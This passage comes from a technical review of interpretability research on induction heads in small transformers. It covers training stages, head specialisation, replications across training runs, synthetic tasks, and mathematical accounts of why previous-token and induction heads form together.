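However, the patching does not test K-composition. The two texts differ only after B and D have occurred, and no position can read from later ones. Head 0.3 therefore writes the same records at B and D in both runs, and patching it can only change what reaches the induction head's query. In the post, head 0.3 mattered for sequences of three tokens and less for sequences of four and five. Those results concern its help with longer matches, not the basic circuit.

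For a two-layer TransformerLens model, the evidence of a connection into the keys comes from Yamagiwa and colleagues' projection-kernel result, which is based on the weights.

### A new model, followed through training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only model with about three million parameters on part of the Pile, a large public text collection. The model has eight heads per layer, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, a context of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. It learns its position vectors but, as in the 2021 models, uses them only to compute queries and keys.

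The researchers divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. Some weight settings near the trained one have a loss within a small amount t of the minimum. If halving t shrinks the volume of these settings by a factor of 2^λ, the coefficient is λ. A direction adds 1/2 to the coefficient if the loss grows with the square of the distance along it, 1/4 if the loss grows with the fourth power, and nothing if the loss is constant. When the coefficient is low, the weights can vary in many ways without much effect on the loss.

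Nobody can compute this volume for a transformer, so the researchers estimated it by sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rose on average. They placed a stage boundary at each point in training where the estimate levelled off.

| Stage | Steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Bigrams, to within 0.3 nats of the best possible match |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Common phrases of three and four tokens; use of position |
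| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token attention begins to rise in two first-layer heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Previous-token attention keeps rising; two induction heads form; in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The researchers drew the boundaries without using attention patterns, so the match between stages and heads is not built into the method. But they describe the match as rough, and have not shown that changes in the coefficient cause changes in the heads.

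This order is expected from how the circuit works, because an induction head has little to match until a previous-token head has recorded which token came before each position. But the two developments overlap. Some first-layer heads already attended more to the previous token in LM2, and the two previous-token heads were still growing stronger while the induction heads formed.

Hoogland and colleagues also found, less expectedly, that the composition scores between the future previous-token heads and the future induction heads began to rise in LM2, before they saw any sign of induction in attention patterns or outputs. This is possible because the score does not depend on where the first head attends. The researchers conclude that the foundations of the circuit form early in training. The shared subspace may have had another use at that point, since the same heads were helping to predict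 common phrases.

### Identifying heads by the predictions they support

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, analyzed each head in the same trained model. Heads 0.1 and 0.4 had already been identified from attention scores as previous-token heads, and 1.6 and 1.7 as induction heads. As a further check, the researchers ablated a head by replacing its output with its average, found the 1,000 predictions that worsened most in a sample of 100,000 texts, and used a program to sort them by type.

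A prediction counted as induction if the next token completed a repeated sequence and the head attended most to the right place, which for an induction head is the first B. The program checked for matching brackets, then phrases with gaps, then ordinary phrases, only if this test failed. A repeated phrase that is also common in the language could therefore count as induction. The test is less suitable for previous-token heads because it measures their attention at the second A, where the model makes the prediction, while the circuit needs the record they write at the first B. The researchers also inspected the predictions by hand.

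The sorting agreed with the attention scores. Of the other 12 heads, one attends mainly to the current token and 11 mostly support memorised phrases or bracket matching. Of the two previous-token heads, 0.1 matters most for proper nouns and 0.4 for dates and runs of spaces.

Ablations throughout training provide some evidence that the previous-token heads serve the circuit. Removing either head harmed the model's performance increasingly during LM4, the stage in which the induction heads formed, as one would expect if the induction heads had begun to use its output. This evidence rests only on timing, because an ablation also removes everything else the head does. The ablation method made little difference: replacing outputs with zeros, averages or values from other texts gave curves of similar shape.

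Removing the current-token head, 0.5, by contrast, hurt performance most during LM4 and less afterwards. In the model Redwood Research studied in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the induction heads' queries relied on processed copies of the current token. In this model, head 0.5 could supply such copies, but nobody has reported testing whether the induction heads use them.

### Two induction heads with different jobs

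To see how each head changed, Wang and colleagues computed the learning coefficient for one head at a time, varying only that head's weights. With their settings, the estimate is 30 times the average rise in loss. They call this a refined coefficient, and refined it further by measuring the loss on a particular kind of text.

At the end of training, the induction heads had lower coefficients than the second-layer heads that memorise phrases. This fits the idea that a single rule takes less information to specify than a long list of phrases. The curves over training also fell into groups that matched the types of head, although each layer had only eight curves and the researchers chose the number of groups by eye. They are more confident in the order of the estimates than in their exact values, because the method assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the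 middle of training.

Heads 1.6 and 1.7 had almost identical coefficients on ordinary training text, but 1.6 had a much higher coefficient on computer code. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that 1.6 would specialise in repetitions typical of code, and the ablations supported this. The model's predictions that worsened most without 1.6 involved more punctuation and special characters than those that worsened most without 1.7.

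The two heads also formed at different times. On code, the coefficient of head 1.7 peaked several thousand steps before that of head 1.6. The researchers then removed each head in turn at every stage of training and measured the in-context learning that remained. The improvement in in-context learning came at about the time of 1.6's peak when they removed 1.7, and at about the time of 1.7's earlier peak when they removed 1.6. The single improvement seen in the intact model is therefore partly the sum of these two.

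At 8,500 steps, the future induction heads and previous-token heads were still helping to predict simple phrases. To track this role, Wang and colleagues measured how much information each head contained about a one-layer model's predictions. At first, this amount followed the same course as the head's coefficient on real text. It fell behind from around LM3, when the two-layer model began to do things that a one-layer model cannot.

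This model also used composition for purposes other than induction. During LM4, the K-composition scores between phrase heads in the two layers rose together, while those between phrase heads and induction heads began to fall. Head 1.5, which closes brackets, came to depend on the first-layer phrase heads when brackets were nested. The researchers showed this by altering only what those heads passed to 1.5, which is a more specific test than removing them. A high K-composition score in a two-layer model is therefore not enough by itself to indicate induction.

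### Four training runs

Wang and colleagues trained three more models in the same way from different random starting weights. The circuit's heads appeared in all of them.

| Run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.6, 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1, 1.3 |

The heads' indices vary between runs because all heads in a layer start out interchangeable. How many of them form also varies, which affects how they can specialize. A model with only one induction head, for example, cannot have one for code and another for everything else. Each run has as many previous-token heads as induction heads, but four runs are too few to suggest that they come in pairs, and in the 2021 model a single previous-token head fed several induction heads.

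In some runs there was no LM3 because the coefficient of the whole model never fell, although the coefficients of the phrase heads always began to fall after LM2. The induction circuit can evidently form without the temporary simplification that Hoogland and colleagues saw beforehand.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reuses the first of these models and likewise includes three further runs with different starting weights and data order. It takes the roles of the heads in the first model from Hoogland and colleagues, so it adds no evidence for those roles. Several papers about one set of weights can look like several replications, so it is better to count separately trained models than papers.

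### What recurs across the models

| Model | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Checks on the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | 1 main head | several | composition scores, eigenvalues |
| Redwood Research | 0.0 | 1.5, 1.6 | swapping queries, keys and values |
| TransformerLens model in *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* | 0.3 | 1.6 | attention patterns, patching |
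| Model in cohlem's notes | 0.7 | 1.4 and one other | attention patterns |
| Wang and colleagues, four runs | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | attention scores, ablation, composition scores |

Every model has at least one first-layer head that attends mainly to the previous token and at least one second-layer head that attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current token. This holds for vocabularies of 5,000 and of about 50,000 tokens, and for eight or twelve heads per layer. The other first-layer heads that feed the second-layer head vary more between models. The 2021 model and the TransformerLens model each have a head that averages over several recent tokens. Redwood's model has several heads that attend to copies of the current token, and each of the four runs by Wang and colleagues has one current-token head.

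The replications differ much more in how they checked for K-composition than in the heads they found. Only Redwood Research replaced the inputs to the keys and measured the effect on the loss. In the other replications, the evidence for K-composition comes from weights, timing or attention patterns that look as expected.

The 2021 models, Redwood's model and the four models of Wang and colleagues all keep position vectors out of the values, which rules out the Q-composition circuit. Their results show that training reliably produces the K-composition circuit when the Q-composition circuit is impossible, but not which one it would produce if both were possible.

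## Minimal circuits trained on synthetic tasks

In ordinary text, it is hard to tell which predictions require induction, and a vocabulary of thousands of tokens makes the weight tables too large to read. A synthetic task avoids both problems. Researchers write the program that generates the data, so they know the right answer to every example and what a model needs to find it. A few dozen tokens and one head per layer can be enough, so researchers can read every weight and retrain the model with one part altered. However, a narrow task may have easier solutions than induction.

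Models trained on synthetic tasks can also show whether training produces the K-composition or the Q-composition circuit when both are possible. The model in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* adds position vectors to the residual stream, so training could have produced either circuit.

### Reading every weight

Each example in that study is a list of item-label pairs followed by one of the items, and the model has to output that item's label. For example, the answer for a 3 b 7 c 1 b is 7. The model has two attention-only layers with one head each and handles 32 tokens and 32 positions.

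The model's residual stream can hold information in only four groups of directions. One group holds the original embeddings, and another holds the first head's output. The second head writes to the other two, one for copies of original embeddings and one for copies of the first head's output. Each group has 64 directions, one for each token and one for each position. The whole model can be written in these directions as three tables of 64 × 64, 128 × 128 and 32 × 256 entries.

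One diagonal dominates each table, and the rest is mostly noise. The first layer's diagonal pairs each position with the one before it, the second layer's pairs each token with the first head's copy of that token, and the output table's pairs each token with the second head's copy. These diagonals are the three parts of the hand-built circuit, so training found the K-composition circuit even though the Q-composition circuit was available.

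Bietti and colleagues had already read weights in a similar way in 2023, treating each matrix as an associative memory. Such a memory stores pairs of vectors as a sum:

    W = Σ_k v_k u_k^T          so that W u_j ≈ v_j

The approximation is good if the u vectors have length one and are nearly perpendicular. The W_QK they wrote down for the induction head has this form and pairs each token with its record. Of the other two parts, the previous-token head's W_QK pairs neighbouring positions, and the induction head's W_OV pairs each token's embedding with a direction that raises the token's own logit.

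Gradient descent tends to build such sums of outer products. If a layer computes logits W x, one training step changes W in proportion to (t − p) x^T, where t is the one-hot vector for the correct token and p is the vector of predicted probabilities. Over many examples, the updates accumulate for pairs of inputs and tokens that occur together more often than the model predicts, and the others tend to cancel. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Bietti and colleagues showed that an induction head can emerge after three gradient steps.

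### Nineteen numbers, three of which matter

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* simplifies the model further to study training. Items and labels become random vectors with D entries. Each head's output goes into new dimensions instead of being added to the old ones, so the two don't overlap. Each item-label pair has its own random position vector p. The item carries p and the label carries Mp, where M is a fixed matrix that swaps the two halves of a vector. The final item, the query, carries no position.

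This model has 28D² weights, or 280,000 for D = 100. The paper proves that training can change them in only 19 independent ways, for any D. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that the data look the same from every direction.

The main argument uses a symmetry of the data, whose distribution doesn't change when all items and labels are multiplied by the same orthogonal matrix E. The average gradient therefore can't change either, so a block G of the gradient that compares two such vectors must satisfy E G E^T = G for every E. Choosing an E that flips the sign of one coordinate shows that the off-diagonal entries in that row and column are zero, and choosing one that swaps two coordinates shows that their diagonal entries are equal. G is therefore a multiple of the identity, so a single number describes it.

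By the end of training, only three of the 19 numbers were large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the query attend to the label whose record matches, and one outputs that label. As a causal check, the researchers trained the model again with the other 16 fixed at zero, and the circuit still formed, slightly sooner.

The unused 16 include those that Q-composition would need. One would make the query attend to the earlier copy of its item, and another would compare the position retrieved there with the position of each label. These probably stayed small because untrained attention is uniform, so every vector starts with an average of everything up to its own position. A label's average contains its own item but no later ones, which already gives the second head a weak signal to match. The query comes after all the pairs, so its average contains every pair's position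 equally and does not single out the right one.

The same starting point explains why longer lists slow training. With N pairs in the list, the right label makes up about 1/(2N) of the average that untrained attention returns. The gradient for copying is therefore proportional to 1/N, and copying emerges in time proportional to N. The gradient for matching is proportional to 1/N², because the record it has to match is also diluted. Previous-token attention emerges last, soon after matching. The whole circuit takes time proportional to N² to form, so doubling the number of pairs should make training take about four times as long.

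Experiments with the three-number model agreed with this prediction. The proof needs further assumptions, including perpendicular vectors and a query that always refers to the last pair, so the exact exponent may not hold for other tasks.

### A match that cannot be memorised

Gonon and colleagues designed their task, Gaussian Match-and-Copy, to leave the model no easier solution. The context consists of T independent random vectors e_1 to e_T. The program picks a hidden position s, makes the query resemble the vector there, and asks for a transformed version of the next vector:

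    query = C e_s + noise          target = W e_(s+1) + noise

C and W stay fixed across examples. The matched vector comes from the same distribution as all the others, so only its correlation with the query distinguishes it. Its position is random, and its successor is independent of it, so there are no pairs to memorise.

The models were standard transformers of the Llama 3 and GPT-2 types, not attention-only like the others so far. In a two-layer model with T = 8 and 16-dimensional vectors, the loss stayed level, dropped sharply and levelled off again. During the drop, the previous-token score in the first layer and the induction score in the second rose from near their random baselines to almost 1. Gonon and colleagues varied the depth from 2 to 32 layers and used contexts of up to 1,024 vectors. Some settings delayed or prevented the drop, but every model that solved the task had high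 scores for both heads.

They then froze the inside of a trained model and fitted new input and output layers for Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The model reached 90 per cent accuracy with at most a third of the computation needed to train one from scratch, so what it had learned was not specific to Gaussian vectors. But this test leaves the connection between the heads intact, so it doesn't show how much each head contributes.

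For a mathematical analysis, Gonon and colleagues fixed the previous-token head and trained only the matrix that compares the query with the records. Fixing the head amounts to giving the second layer smeared keys with a full shift. Under several technical conditions, if the loss approaches zero, the matrix's size grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and its direction approaches the one that best separates true matches from false ones.

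In that regime, the smallest lead of a true match over a false one is about half the natural logarithm of the number of training steps, plus a constant. Training ten times as long would add only about 1.15 to the lead. Each doubling of the context requires another 0.69, so sharp attention over long contexts could take a lot of training in this simplified model.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed during training

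Both scores rise as the loss drops, but this does not show which part of the circuit was delaying the others. To find out, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a method they call clamping, in which they fixed some activations at ideal values throughout training while the rest of the model learned.

Their sequences contained two Omniglot images, each followed by a label, and then one of the two images again. Labels changed from sequence to sequence. The model had two attention-only layers, with eight heads in the second. It first learned to choose between the two labels present, which gives 50 per cent accuracy, and stayed at that level for a long time. Accuracy then rose to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed, and the model also handled new images and new pairs of labels.

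All eight second-layer heads showed some induction behaviour. Removing any one of them barely changed accuracy, except for head 3, whose removal lowered it by about one percentage point. But with head 3 as the only second-layer head, accuracy was about 98 per cent, much the same as with the other seven and no head 3. The heads' contributions add up, and the weaker heads together can make up for the loss of the strongest. If heads had only been removed one at a time, nearly all of them would have looked useless.

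The first layer was redundant too. Three of its heads attended to the previous token, and each alone was enough to raise at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. Singh and colleagues conclude that previous-token heads and induction heads are connected many-to-many rather than one-to-one. They also found some V-composition, which the original account did not.

For the clamping experiments, they kept only head 3 in the second layer. The table shows how the loss fell with different parts fixed.

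| Parts fixed | Parts left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole circuit | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Previous-token attention pattern | Everything else | Similar plateau and drop |
| First layer's attention and output | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
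| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |

A perfect previous-token attention pattern did not remove the plateau, so learning to attend to the previous token can't have been the only obstacle. The curve became smooth or nearly smooth only when the model had a single part left to learn. Singh and colleagues therefore divide the circuit into three interacting parts: the first layer, matching and copying. Earlier work had mostly treated copying as easy.

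Adding more kinds of image slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more labels slowed only copying. Both changes delayed the whole circuit, so the timing of the drop alone would not have shown which part was slower to learn.

### Why both heads appear together

Singh and colleagues explain the plateau with a toy model in which the output is a product of three learned quantities. With single numbers and a target of 1, the loss and the rate of change of one factor are

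    L = ½ (1 − abc)²          da/dt = bc (1 − abc)

The rate of change of a contains the product bc. If b and c are small, improving a has little effect on the output, so a hardly changes. The same holds for b and c.

If a, b and c all start at 0.1, they take about 8.1 units of time to reach 0.5, when their product is still only 0.125. In the next 1.4 units they reach 0.9 and the product rises to 0.73. The loss seems to fall suddenly, although each number follows a smooth curve. If b and c are fixed at 1, a goes from 0.1 to 0.5 in 0.6 units and there is no plateau. If all three start at 0.01, they take about 98 units to reach 0.5.

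In the induction circuit, storing information about the previous token reduces the loss only if a later head uses it to find a match, and the match helps only if that head copies the right token. As one part improves, the others receive a stronger gradient, so they improve together.

The toy model's defect is that its factors never change if they all start at zero, so something must first move them away from zero. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) identifies two effects that do this in a model trained on Markov chains, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A model that doesn't know these probabilities can estimate them by finding earlier occurrences of the current state and counting what followed.

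They reduced a two-layer attention-only transformer to eight numbers plus its preferences for relative positions. In training, two quantities dominated. One, δ, is the first layer's preference for the previous position, and the other, β, is the strength of matching in the second layer. At first the model predicts from the overall frequency of each state. A rough calculation at that point gives only a term in the product βδ, as in the toy model, but a more careful one gives each quantity a small rate of its own:

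    dβ/dt ≈ I H_N / (3N)          dδ/dt ≈ F / (3N)

N is the sequence length, H_N is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N, and I is a positive constant that depends on the chains. F is about 0.08 for the ten-state chains in this study.

The training signal for matching comes from the uneven averages that untrained attention produces. States that often follow the current state tend to have slightly more copies of it before them, so even these averages carry some information about which state comes next. The training signal for previous-token attention arises because, averaged over random chains, the next state is slightly more likely than chance to be the one that came just before the current state. The first head can therefore improve predictions by copying the previous state directly to the output, without the second head. The final circuit does not use the first head this way.

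To test this account, Gibson and colleagues replaced the second-to-last state of each sequence with a random draw, which removes the second effect. Matching still grew in proportion to training time t, but previous-token attention now grew as t², as expected if only β drove its growth.

The two heads therefore appear together because each makes the other more useful, and they start to grow because each is slightly useful alone. Which one develops first depends on the setting. Matching grew before previous-token attention both here and in the item-label study, whereas previous-token attention rose first in the text model that Hoogland and colleagues followed. The previous-token head is more useful on its own in text, where it can help predict common phrases, which could explain the difference.

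The effect of context length also depends on the task. For Markov chains with fixed-length training, the predicted time to form the circuit grows as N / ln N, where N is the context length. Doubling the context from 512 to 1,024 states would therefore multiply the time by about 1.8, compared with 4 for doubling the item-label list. One plausible reason is that each of ten states occurs about 100 times on average in 1,024 steps, while each item in a list occurs only once before the query. Gibson and colleagues confirmed their formula using gradient descent with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous ones, but they say that more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings introduce effects the formula does not cover.

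### Matches that differ from the textbook account

The full transformer in Gibson and colleagues' study also had an MLP layer after each attention layer, and its circuit was connected differently. The induction head's queries, keys and values all came mainly through the first MLP layer, rather than directly from the embeddings and the previous-token head. The researchers found this by replacing the vector passed between two components with its average over many sequences and measuring how much the predictions changed.

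The second head still matched the current state against earlier ones and read out what followed, so the overall computation was the same. The attention-only version shows that the connection between the heads doesn't need to pass through an MLP. But a composition score multiplies the two heads' matrices directly and ignores any MLP layer between them, so it could miss a connection like this one. Redwood Research found something comparable in its text model, where the queries used copies of the current token that the first layer had processed.

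Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, found another variation. Their model reads assignments such as b = 17 and then computes a sum such as b + 19, modulo 59. It has two layers with one head each and an MLP layer only at the end. The first head copies each variable's name into the position of the number assigned to it, and copies the names of the variables in the sum into the final position. The second head compares the two sets of copies, so it needs first-layer output in both its queries and its keys, whereas the basic induction circuit needs it only in the keys.

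The first head is also less general than a normal previous-token head. Exoo and colleagues tested its query-key matrix on every pair of embeddings and found that numbers attended more strongly to variables. Attention scores also generally increased towards later positions, but this was not enough to select the previous token. The head found the right token only because the format never puts a variable two places before a number. On input with a different format, it might not attend to the previous token.

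Even in a textbook induction circuit, a match can be partial. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) studies Markov chains in which the next token depends on the last k tokens. It constructs a two-layer circuit whose first layer has k heads, each copying the token from a different number of places back. The second layer compares the last k tokens with the k tokens before each source. If every matching token adds β to the score, a source with r matches gets a weight of e^(βr).

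Suppose k = 2 and β = 3, and the context contains one full match, 40 partial matches and 200 sources with no match. The full match gets 0.29 of the attention, and the partial matches together get 0.57. With β = 6, the full match gets 0.91. The circuit counts exact matches alone only in the limit as β goes to infinity, which is the case that most earlier theory covers.

Spreading attention like this can help when a pair of tokens has occurred only once, because what followed it then is poor evidence of what will follow now. Contexts that share just one token add information, and classical language models combine long and short contexts for the same reason. A start token can also reduce reliance on a single occurrence. It attracts a fixed amount of attention whatever the context, so it can act like a small count added to every possible next token. D'Angelo and colleagues found that trained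 transformers relied on partial matches without a start token and used the added counts with one. They combined the two methods when related contexts had similar continuations. A low attention weight on the exact match therefore doesn't necessarily mean the head is badly trained.

### Shortcuts in synthetic tasks

A model can also solve a task without an induction head. Gibson and colleagues trained their full transformer on sequences from a fixed set of K Markov chains. With K below about 94, the model learned to identify the chain behind each sequence and used that chain's probabilities, which were stored in its weights. The first layer still attended to the previous state, but the second averaged over the whole sequence instead of searching for a match. When they inserted the average from one chain into a sequence from another, the model's predictions followed the inserted chain.

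A high previous-token score in such a model is therefore not evidence of an induction circuit. The circuit can also be temporary. With K between 94 and an estimated 7,000, the model first learned induction and later switched to memorised chains. The lower threshold seems to depend on which solution develops faster. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the growth of previous-token attention without changing the architecture, the threshold roughly doubled.

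Gonon and colleagues point out other ways a model can solve the task without induction. If the tokens to match always come from the same small set, a model can learn a rule that responds only to those tokens. If the matched token has a different average from the rest, the model can find it without comparing it with the query.

Fixed spacing allows an especially simple shortcut. In a toy replication posted on a forum, each sequence was one random block of six letters repeated four times. After the first block, the next letter is always the one five places back from the current letter, so a head can find it from position alone. A one-layer model with smeared keys learned to use this shortcut in two of its four heads, even though its architecture made matching possible.

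The models also learned which letters to avoid. Once a block has appeared, it leaves at most six candidates for the next letter, and the current letter is rarely the right one. In both the one-layer and two-layer models, the direct path lowered the current letter's logit, with an eigenvalue positivity close to −1. Two heads in the smeared model lowered the logits of the last few letters. In an ordinary language model, ruling out a few of 50,000 tokens would help very little.

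Judging from these weights, the models should fail on blocks with doubled letters, such as AABBCC. The loss on such sequences was 2.31 in both the smeared one-layer model and the ordinary two-layer model, compared with 1.24 and 1.40 on random test sequences. Even the test losses were well above the minimum. If the loss averages the 23 predictions after the first letter, that minimum is about 0.71, because only the other five letters of the first block are unpredictable.

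The two models also behaved differently when given two different blocks in a row, a kind of input absent from their training data. The two-layer model strongly favoured repeating the first block (a loss of 0.73, against 6.42 for the second), while the smeared model slightly favoured repeating the second (0.73, against 0.99 for the first). Eigenvalues and attention patterns suggested that the two-layer model used K-composition, but the replication's author was less confident about how that model worked.
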